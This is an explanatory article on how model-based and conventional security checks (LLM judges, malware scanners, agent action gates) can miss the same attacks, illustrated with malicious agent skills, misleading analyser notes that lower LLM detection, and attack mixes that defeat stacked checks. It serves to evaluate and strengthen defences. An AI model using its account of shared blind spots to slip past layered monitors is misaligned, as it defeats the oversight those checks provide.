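# Correlated failures between model-based and conventional security checks

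## Two kinds of security check and how both can miss the same attack

A security check examines an item, such as a software package, a piece of code or a command that an AI agent is about to run, and judges whether it is harmful. A *conventional check* applies fixed rules, signatures of known malware, program analysis or a narrow statistical classifier. A *model-based check* uses a large language model (LLM) to read the item and judge it. Package registries and the gates around AI agents now often run both kinds on the same item, in the hope that each will catch some of what the other misses. The benefit of combining them depends on how many harmful items get past both, which can't be determined from the accuracy of each check alone.

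### One package, three scanners

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's own computer. Its packages, called skills, are mostly written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill named "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged. The skill's archive held almost no code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM, read the instructions and flagged them because they required the user to download and run a program from an untrusted source. When VirusTotal scanned that program separately, several antivirus engines identified it as malicious.

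The engines could recognise the malware, but the package did not contain the file. The LLM flagged the skill from its instructions alone. A static analyser, which searches code and text for dangerous patterns without running anything, might have matched the instructions if it had a rule about untrusted download sources. An analyser that only traces data through code would have had almost nothing to trace.

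Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, set out what each of ClawHub's three scanners reads and where it is blind:

| Scanner | What it reads | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (signatures and reputation) | Bundled files, links and domains | What the instructions would lead an agent to do; excessive permissions |
| Static analysis | Patterns in bundled code and text | The purpose of the code, and whether the skill discloses it |
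| SkillSpector (partly LLM-based) | Instructions, declared capabilities, metadata | Behaviour at run time; some bundled code; malware reputation |

None of the three fully observes what the agent does once it runs the skill.

A check can also miss an attack in the material it examines. In July 2026, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, began scanning packages before release. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that four releases carrying a known worm passed the scan that September. The worm's hash, a fingerprint that identifies a file exactly, had been public for months.

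### Misses, false alarms and stacks

A *miss* is a harmful item that a check does not stop. A *false alarm* is a harmless item that a check flags or blocks. Counting either requires a *reference label*, the verdict that the analyst treats as true. A *stack* is two or more checks on the same item, with a stated rule for combining their verdicts, and a *joint miss* is a harmful item that every check in the stack misses. Joint misses happen in practice. In May 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill still on ClawHub whose audit page showed a pass from VirusTotal, static analysis and the LLM review, although the group describes the LLM review as unfinished.

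Security checks often have more than two possible verdicts. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm publishes a new package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. ClawHub approves, warns or blocks, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Whether a hold or a warning counts as stopping the item can greatly change a check's measured miss rate. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested fixed rules and LLM judges on proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One judge referred 47 of these to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss.

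One common arrangement blocks an item if either check flags it. A harmful item then gets through only when both checks miss it, but a false alarm from either check blocks a harmless one. Another common arrangement blocks an item only when both checks flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets an attack through if either check misses it.

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both rules on the same pairs of tools, using 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. One pair combined GuardDog, a conventional scanner that matches code against rules and traces data flow, with IntelGuard, which has an LLM compare the code with examples of known malware. The false-alarm rates below follow from their reported precision and recall.

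| Arrangement | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog alone | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard alone | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Block if either flags | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Block only if both flag | 13.7% | 0.4% |

The third arrangement saves time by passing only the packages flagged by the first check to the second. GuardDog takes 2.55 seconds per package, while SocketAI, an LLM-based detector in the same comparison, takes 146. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast check on every package and having an LLM verify only the minority it flags. The LLM then never reads a package that the first check cleared, so it can't correct the first check's misses, and it adds a miss whenever it dismisses a correct flag. This arrangement therefore misses the same attacks as the both-must-flag rule.

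Such dismissals are a real risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports a test on 200 static-analysis warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Systems that left the final decision to an LLM dismissed some of the confirmed bugs, whichever model they used. Another design used the LLM only to collect the relevant code and left the decision to a precise static analyser. It kept all 40 bugs and removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model.

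ClawHub runs a looser version, in which an LLM reviewer (GPT-5.5 for nearly all skills) checks every skill, whether or not a scanner flagged it. The reviewer receives the output of all three scanners and information about the skill's origin. It can catch what the scanners missed, but its verdict depends partly on theirs.

### Equal miss rates, different joint misses

Take 1,000 harmful items, a conventional check that misses 100 of them and a model-based check that also misses 100. Sorting the items by both verdicts might give this table:

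| | Model-based check catches | Model-based check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional check catches** | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| **Conventional check misses** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The totals give the two separate miss rates, and those are what an evaluation of a single check reports. They do not determine the four cells inside. The 10 joint misses here are what *independence* would produce, the condition under which the joint miss rate equals the product of the separate rates (10% of 10% is 1%). Any whole number from 0 to 100 would fit the same totals:

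| Joint misses | Only one check misses | Both catch | Attacks through if either flag blocks | Attacks through if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 180 | 810 | 10 | 190 |
| 100 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

The *conditional miss rate*, the share of one check's misses that the other also misses, rises from 0% in the top row through 10% to 100% in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the second check catches 90% of attacks when tested alone but none that the first check misses. The last column moves in the opposite direction. When both checks must flag an item, an attack gets through if either check misses it, so fewer attacks get through when the misses overlap. A second check added for extra coverage belongs under the either-flag rule, where only attacks that both checks miss get through.

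### Why the misses might differ

Different inputs are the plainest reason. The "Yahoo Finance" instructions meant nothing to a signature engine and a good deal to an LLM.

Even two conventional checks can miss different attacks if they work differently. Cerebro and MalPacDetector, two of the trained classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, miss largely different packages. Cerebro turns sequences of program behaviour into numerical representations, while MalPacDetector records 24 yes-or-no features of the code. Two versions of a third tool, SAP, apply different classifiers to the same 140 features and miss almost the same set of packages.

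What a check reads and how it reaches a verdict better predict its likely misses than whether it is model-based or conventional. SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet SocketAI caught 44% of the malicious packages and IntelGuard caught 94%. SocketAI prompted the model to judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, whereas IntelGuard gave the model known malware for comparison.

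### Why the misses might coincide

Two checks that examine the same evidence can both miss an attack that the evidence doesn't show. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that fetched the later stages of its malware only when it ran. A signature scanner and an LLM could both examine the loader inside the package, but neither could examine code that had not been downloaded yet. The agent gates in Yang's test had a similar limit, because the rules and the LLM judges all worked from the text of the proposed action. Every tool that Guo and colleagues evaluated analysed server-side code, so the tools could only partly detect attacks that alter web pages in the browser. GuardDog detected 27% of those attacks, and even IntelGuard detected only 62.5%, compared with 98.5% of data theft attacks.

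A rule set, a trained classifier and an LLM's library of examples can all be built from the same public record of known malware. If that record omits a kind of attack, or labels it harmless, all three may miss it. The reference labels used to score the tools can have the same gap, which hides the shared misses from the evaluation. Guo and colleagues used GuardDog and OSSGadget, two of the tools under test, to locate the sensitive operations that human experts then judged. An attack that neither tool pointed to was presumably less likely to be labeled malicious, although the data did include 68 packages that neither tool flagged.

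Some attacks are harder than others for every check to detect, whatever its mechanism, because they look like ordinary software. Malware that steals credentials, for instance, uses the same function calls as legitimate login libraries. This variation in difficulty, called *shared difficulty*, can make independently built checks miss the same attacks even when the checks have no flaw in common.

When one check reads the other's output, the first check's error can become the second's. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked LLMs to audit C and C++ functions using notes from a static analyser, some true and some fabricated. When false notes described a missing safety check as present in a vulnerable function, deepseek-chat detected 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% when it had true notes about the same operations. Detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False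 alarms had no such effect. When a repaired function was falsely flagged as lacking a safeguard, deepseek-chat looked for the safeguard, found it, and cleared the function more often than before.

That asymmetry is a problem for stacked checks, because a first check that misses something and reports the code as safe gives the next check a false assurance. Models that flagged nearly everything were hard to mislead, however. The assurances were also made up for the experiment, so a real analyser's errors might do more or less harm. Verifying each note against the code in a separate call recovered 12 points for one model and about half that for a second, though the second gain could have been chance.

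Related tests support this to varying degrees. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about an earlier evaluation lowered the scores that seven of eight models gave, though code review was the least affected kind of task. Letting the model gather its own evidence may not be enough to prevent this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two LLM judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had also received a false pre-screening note still marked the run as failed. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), when a model writes code under an analyser's guidance, "the analyzer's blind spot becomes the system's". On one of the paper's benchmarks, 9% to 12% of the guided corrections cleared the alert but left the code insecure.

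### Disagreement between flags

Two checks can disagree often and still miss the same attacks, because the disagreement rate counts all traffic, most of which is usually harmless.

Two checks that often disagree can still miss more of the same attacks than two that rarely disagree. Suppose 9,000 harmless items are added to the 1,000 harmful ones. In one pair, both checks miss the same 100 attacks, and each raises 900 false alarms on different harmless items, so they disagree on 1,800 of the 10,000 items. In another pair, neither check raises false alarms, and each misses 100 attacks that the other catches. These checks disagree on only 200 items, a ninth as many, and have no joint misses.

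False alarms also account for most of the disagreement between real tools. In the npm comparison, GuardDog and Packj, a tool that flags any package calling a sensitive function, differed on thousands of packages, mostly because of Packj's false alarms. Adding Packj to a stack that already had GuardDog would introduce about 6,000 new false alarms.

Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the flagged skills on ClawHub were flagged by only one of the three scanners. This suggests that the scanners detect different things, but it doesn't measure what all three missed, because it covers only skills that at least one of them flagged. Of the 206 skills that the registry finally judged malicious, 50 had no flag from any scanner. Some of those 50 may not be joint misses, because the final verdicts came from the LLM reviewer rather than human analysts, and the registry also judges some tools malicious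 for breaking its policies, such as one that openly promotes getting past bot detection.

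## What layered-defence arguments assume about independence

The quickest way to estimate what share of attacks gets past two checks is to multiply their miss rates, which doesn't require running both checks on the same items. If a signature scanner and an LLM judge each miss 10% of attacks, the estimate is 1%, and a third check with the same miss rate would lower it to 0.1%.

Measuring a very low miss rate directly takes many trials. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of redundancy in safety-critical software, says that 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and once in 10,000 requires 46,000. By the same formula, once in 100 requires about 460. A developer who wants to claim that at most one attack in 10,000 gets through could test the whole stack on 46,000 attacks, or test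 each of two checks on 460 and multiply the two miss rates.

Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks gives their joint miss rate only if the checks miss independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at the failure rates life-critical systems need. Confirming independence would require observing joint failures, which takes the long test that multiplication was supposed to replace.

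### The exact joint miss rate

Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates, and *phi* for the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the first check missed an item, and whether the second did. Then, exactly:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only for a joint miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Phi is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply it in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an LLM to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.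 They note that multiplying the miss rates is the special case in which phi is zero.

Small correlations matter more than they seem to, especially for good checks:

| Phi | Joint misses if each check misses 10% | Joint misses if each check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

At a phi of 0.1, multiplying the two checks' miss rates gives about half the true joint miss rate for the weaker pair and one-eleventh of it for the stronger pair. Improving each check separately therefore makes the multiplied figure less reliable, unless phi also falls.

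The joint miss rate has limits that hold for any value of phi. It can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every joint miss is a miss by each check. It also can't be lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that is positive. For example, if one check misses 70% of attacks and another misses 60%, at least 30% of attacks must get past both. For good checks, the lower limit is zero.

The same limits restrict phi. For two checks that each miss 10%, phi can't fall below −0.11, which it reaches when they have no misses in common. If one misses 10% and the other 30%, phi can't rise above 0.51, which it reaches when the weaker check catches nothing that the stronger one missed, so phi can be moderate even when the weaker check adds nothing.

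The formula also assumes that both checks judge the same item. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a layer that rewrites a prompt changes what the next layer receives. ClawHub's LLM reviewer reads the scanners' output, so testing the reviewer alone would not measure its miss rate in the stack.

### Why separately built versions fail together

The theory of phi began with a problem in aviation and nuclear software. In *N-version programming*, an idea from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output, in the hope that the teams' mistakes will be unrelated. LLMs have now made extra versions easy to produce, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

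Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development does not produce independent failures, even when the teams have no contact. Of all the programs that programmers might write for a task, let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x, which later authors call the difficulty of x. If two programs are drawn independently at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², so their failures on that input are independent.

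A user does not run one fixed input, however. Across all inputs, each program fails at the average of θ, which we can call p, and both fail at the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

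The same argument applies to security checks, with attacks in place of inputs and misses in place of failures. Suppose two checks each miss 2% of one half of the attacks and 38% of the other half, so each misses 20% overall. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 4%, but the true rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², which is 7.24%. An attack that the first check misses has a 95% chance of being from the harder half, so the second check misses it 36.2% of the time instead of 20%. This happens even if the checks share no code, data or bugs.

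More checks of this kind widen the gap:

| Checks in the stack | Multiplication predicts | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00% | 7.24% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 2.74% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.04% |

Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern in a hypothetical population of programs that fail, on average, on 2 inputs in 10,000. They gave the inputs difficulties that seemed realistic to them, with no input defeating more than 10% of the programs. A majority vote among five versions cut failures roughly a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, when five would have been enough under independence.

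The theorem describes the average over pairs drawn from a population. A particular pair can do better than that average, and two programs that fail on entirely separate inputs never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing conclusions from one such pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses. The population average is little help to somebody who already has two checks, because only that pair matters to them. The identity with phi applies directly to their pair, and they have to count the joint misses.

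### When different methods find different attacks hard

The 1985 model gives both programs the same difficulty at every input. That suits two teams working from one specification, or perhaps two LLM judges with the same prompt. It is a poor description of a signature scanner beside an LLM. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each development method have its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The derivation is otherwise the same, and the variance becomes a covariance:

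P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In the example, keep the first check as it was and change only which attacks the second finds hard:

| Second check | Misses in the first check's easy half | Misses in the first check's hard half | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same half hard | 2% | 38% | 7.24% |
| Finds both halves equally hard | 20% | 20% | 4.00% |
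| Finds the opposite half hard | 38% | 2% | 0.76% |

The second check misses 20% of attacks in every row. In the bottom row, the joint miss rate is well below the product of the two checks' individual miss rates, which is what people hope for when they use an LLM alongside a rule set.

Littlewood and colleagues could see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation between difficulty functions in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in one set of experimental data and a negative one in another, but the negative result came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. The npm comparison described earlier is a similar reason for caution about security checks, because 2.6% of the malicious packages got past both GuardDog and IntelGuard, about four times the 0.6% expected if the two tools' misses were independent.

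If two methods are equally reliable on average and their difficulty functions differ at all, pairing one version from each gives fewer joint failures on average than pairing two versions from the same method. This holds even when the covariance between the difficulty functions is positive.

The qualification about equal reliability matters because a second check can be very different from the first and also unreliable. Suppose the second check misses 90% of the attacks in the first check's easy half and 40% of those in its hard half. Its covariance with the first check is negative, yet 8.5% of attacks get past both, more than with the similar check in the top row. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that under majority voting, mixing methods can make a system worse than using one method throughout. The advantage of different methods applies when one success is enough, as in a stack that blocks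 an item if either check flags it.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

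Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases. Six programs never failed, the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs.

On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their own observed rates, more than one would have been expected to fail on only about 126 inputs. The gap was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

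About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, programmers had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Some checked only for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the joint failures the researchers had examined by then involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university can't explain them.

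Redundancy still helped. Across all possible majority-voting groups of three programs, the average failure rate was about 40 in a million, compared with 700 in a million for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, based on their separate failure counts. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

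### Objections from defenders of multi-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped found the field, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes and answers their objections.

Much of the criticism was that the programs had been developed casually and tested inadequately, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. The average failure rate in Kelly's study was 0.27, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that his 100 inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing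 was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Better programming would lower each program's failure rate, but it would make the failures independent only if it removed shared failures at least as effectively as the rest, and nobody had shown that it would.

The critics also said their own results were different. In a later UCLA study of six programs, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look nothing alike. Many of the coincident failures in their own data came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. A NASA team that included Kelly did test for it, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and rejected it too. That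 replication seems to me the most persuasive part of the reply, since one of the critics took part in it.

Joseph thought that only matching errors should count, because if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the voter can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has still failed. This dispute applies less to security checks, because two checks that both clear an attack have given the same wrong answer, and there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

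The objection about scale is stronger. The programs averaged about 550 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. The UCLA programs were also small, as Knight and Leveson pointed out, but that doesn't make either experiment representative. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They said that N-version programming might still work, but that it might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

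### Attackers and common causes

In all of this work, inputs come from some fixed pattern of use, which isn't true of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the argument about redundancy to security, where, as Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, the common cause of failure is an adversary.

A change in the mix of attacks can raise joint misses while lowering phi. In the earlier example, half the attacks were hard for both checks. If attackers learn to send hard attacks 90% of the time, joint misses rise from 7.24% to 13%, while phi falls from 0.20 to 0.05 because the attacks are now more alike in difficulty. If every attack were hard, phi would be zero, and multiplying the two miss rates would give exactly the right joint rate, 14.4%. A low phi therefore doesn't show that a stack is safe, and a phi measured on one mix of attacks may not hold for another. Attackers who change each attack in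 response to the checks raise further problems.

Reliability engineers commonly allow for common causes with a *beta factor*: the share of a component's failures that come from causes which disable all the redundant components at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error. For two components that each fail with probability p, the usual approximation is:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10% and β at 10%, the joint miss rate is 1.81%, of which 1% comes from the common cause. When failures are rare, β and phi are nearly equal. The two approaches give increasingly different results as more checks are added. A third check lowers the total to 1.07%, but adding more can never lower it below 1%. In the difficulty model, by contrast, each new check has another chance to catch the hard attacks, so joint misses keep falling, though more slowly than multiplying the individual miss rates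 predicts.

Checks that read only a package's contents all miss malicious code that the package downloads when it runs, so adding more of these checks can't eliminate those misses. Malware that resembles a login library is hard to detect, but another check may catch some of it. The beta factor can't represent negative covariance. Engineers also set its value from failure records or design checklists for physical equipment, so an analyst can't reuse those values for an LLM paired with a signature scanner.

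### What published arguments claim

"Layers help" can mean several things, which need different amounts of evidence. The table takes two checks that each miss 10% of attacks, with a rule that blocks an item if either flags it:

| Claim about adding the second check | What must be true | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| It lets no more attacks through | The second check doesn't weaken the first | 10% or less |
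| It stops some attacks that the first misses | The second catches at least one of the first's misses | Below 10% |
| The miss rates multiply | Phi is zero | 1% |
| Multiplication is a safe upper estimate | Phi is zero or negative | 1% or less |

The first two claims are modest and usually easy to defend, though they don't account for extra false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same distinction, noting that a positive correlation reduces the gain from a second layer but doesn't eliminate it. Evidence that a second layer stopped something supports the second claim but is almost no help in judging the third.

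Some writing on AI safeguards relies on the third claim, or something close to it. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, Verma and colleagues (2025) recommend stacking LLM defences explicitly because the defences' mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed object that researchers in this area infer from apparent differences in mechanism that defences fail differently, without measuring whether they do. The objection is fair, since Knight and Leveson's programs differed in structure, algorithms and length and still failed together.

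AI companies tend to use a looser phrase. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle" for measures that include alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block outputs, and monitoring. "Defense in depth" commits a company to having several layers but not to any figure for how often they fail together, so a reader who multiplies the layers' miss rates is adding the assumption that they fail independently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* promises reports, consistent with the same principle, on how the company will design strong safeguards and "verify their effectiveness". Verifying each safeguard separately would support the modest claims in the table but would leave the joint miss rate unknown.

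A safety case that gave a number for the whole stack would have to close that gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and as an aspiration that is hard to meet with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to Littlewood and colleagues, civil aviation guidelines let a company claim credit for diverse software only if it demonstrates the specific benefit. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's airworthiness certification did not rely on it.

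## Collecting verdicts that can be compared

Counting joint misses takes a set of items with known answers and a verdict from every check on every item. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the harm that the checks are supposed to stop.
2. Sample harmful and harmless items.
3. Obtain a reference label for each item without using the checks' verdicts.
4. Run every check on exactly the same items, including those that another check has already blocked.
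5. Store each check's raw verdict separately, with the time and the version.

A mistake at any step can change the number of joint misses a great deal while barely moving either check's own miss rate.

### Defining the harm and choosing the items

Which check looks weak depends on whether the evaluator counts suspicious or malicious skills as harmful. Koc and colleagues report that on ClawHub, SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that the registry finally judged suspicious but only 7% of those it judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the suspicious skills and 73% of the malicious ones.

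Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, audited ClawHub's scanners against human judgment. Under their codebook, annotators were to flag a skill if they found a specific concern that warranted human review, which covers more than malware. A sensitive capability alone was not enough to flag a skill. Skills with too little evidence to judge went in a separate category.

The sample has to include items that no check flagged. If people review only flagged items, they will never find a joint miss. Medical researchers call a milder form of this problem partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination, and that leaving out patients who don't get it makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

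Xiong and Zhang drew 100 of their 180 cases from skills that no scanner had flagged, and weighted each case by the number of skills it represented. They estimated that about 37 of the 154 unflagged skills (24%) deserved a flag. Those figures come from a pool of 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive, not from the whole registry.

Near-copies are another problem, because an attack that appears 40 times can turn one joint miss into 40. For *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files for testing malware classifiers, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) compared the files they had selected from each week and discarded near-duplicates.

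The test items should also be new to both checks. Yang's rules missed about 6% of attacks in the collection that developers had used to tune them and 53% in an outside collection, though the outside collection also covered cloud systems that the rules did not target. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that an LLM may have seen public benchmarks during training. If either check was tuned or trained on the test items, it will miss fewer of them than it would of new items, and the test will undercount joint misses.

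### How labels create or hide correlation

Take 500 attacks and two checks that each miss 50 of them independently, so that they share 5 misses. A few wrong labels are enough to change the result:

| Labels | Attacks counted | Misses by each check | Joint misses | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| The 5 shared misses labeled harmless | 495 | 45 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 10 harmless items labeled as attacks, which both checks clear | 510 | 60 | 15 | 0.15 |

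In the last row, both checks were right about the ten extra items. Because the labels were wrong, those verdicts were counted as joint misses, which tripled the total.

Antivirus votes tend to produce the error in the middle row. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus engines detected it and benign if none did, and discarded everything in between. An attack that every engine misses therefore gets a benign label, and the evaluation doesn't count it as a shared miss. If an LLM flags that attack, the evaluation records a false alarm, although this is the kind of catch that would justify adding an LLM.

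Labels are more reliable when they are assigned after a delay. Joyce and colleagues made sure that VirusTotal had rescanned apparently benign files at least 30 days after their first submission. They also collected 6,315 files that no engine detected at first but that enough engines detected later for the files to be labelled malicious. An evaluator should therefore record the checks' verdicts when an item first appears and assign the label later. Malware that no engine ever detects will still count as benign. The meaning of a fixed threshold can also change over time, because VirusTotal changes which engines it includes, as *Maat* (2020) points out.

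Labels decided by a vote among the checks under test are even worse. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of LLM-written C and C++ functions, labels a function vulnerable if at least two of three static-analysis tools flag it, safe if none does, and uncertain if only one does. At most one tool can therefore have missed any function labeled vulnerable, so testing the same tools against these labels would show no joint misses between any two of them, however many they really share.

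*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term "incorporation bias" for cases where the test being evaluated is part of the standard used to judge it. Snyk (2026), a security company, used its own scanner's findings as the reference set when it tested Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects. The scanner therefore scored 100%, which Snyk says is not a measure of accuracy. In one project, all 25 model runs reported a database vulnerability that the scanner had missed and that Snyk now considers probably real. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw in code that never reached a database. The scoring counted both as findings outside the reference set.

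Labels from an LLM favour LLM checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Using one model's answers as the truth inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the one used as the judge. ClawHub's final verdicts carry the same risk because an LLM produced them.

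A numerical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases, and the reference test detects only half of them but raises no false alarms. The test appears to detect 80% if the two tests' errors are unrelated, but 96% if their results on true cases have a correlation of 0.4. With the same numbers, an LLM check scored against an LLM labeler would have a measured miss rate of 4% instead of 20%, while the measured miss rate of a conventional check whose errors were unrelated to the labeler's would still be correct. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests' accuracy only when, as here, one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

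Human labels avoid some of these problems if the annotators can't see the checks' verdicts. Someone who knows that a scanner raised an alarm may search harder for a reason to support it. Xiong and Zhang's two annotators independently judged every case without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed their disagreements and kept the original labels on file.

Discarding disputed cases leaves the easier ones. One of Yang's collections began with 224 cases labelled with help from an LLM. A human annotator disagreed with 31 of the labels, and the developers dropped those cases. All 31 disputes were between neighbouring verdicts, such as "warn" and "block", and cases near a boundary are probably harder for the checks too. In the earlier example of two checks that each miss 2% of an easy half and 38% of a hard half, discarding the hard half would reduce the joint miss rate from 7.24% to 0.04%.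 Evaluators can instead keep disputed cases, mark them, and report results with and without them.

Human labels can also be wrong, so a conclusion deserves more trust if it holds under two sets of labels than if it depends on one. Alotaibi and Ahmed had an LLM grade whether jailbreaks had succeeded, then had one of the authors label 618 of the responses without seeing the grades. The author agreed with the grader on 79% of a sample of responses where it had given the same verdict five times, but on only 56% of those where its verdicts had split. Using the human labels instead raised the measured success of the attacks by up to 6 percentage points but did not change the paper's conclusion about which defences fail together.

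### Running every check on the same item

Two checks have judged the same item only if they received the same version of it. Xiong and Zhang required every file in a skill to match the archived copy in size and hash, so only 276 of 61,990 skills qualified. If an attack is rewritten separately to defeat each check, the checks also receive different items, and their verdicts don't show whether both would fail on the same one.

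Production logs often lack some of the verdicts needed to compare two checks. If a system stops at the first block, the second check never runs on what the first one caught. An analyst can still count how many of the first check's misses the second also misses, but can't calculate the second check's overall miss rate, and therefore can't calculate phi. When one check normally reads another's output, as ClawHub's LLM reviewer does, the evaluator needs one run without that output to compare the two checks and another with it to measure the stack.

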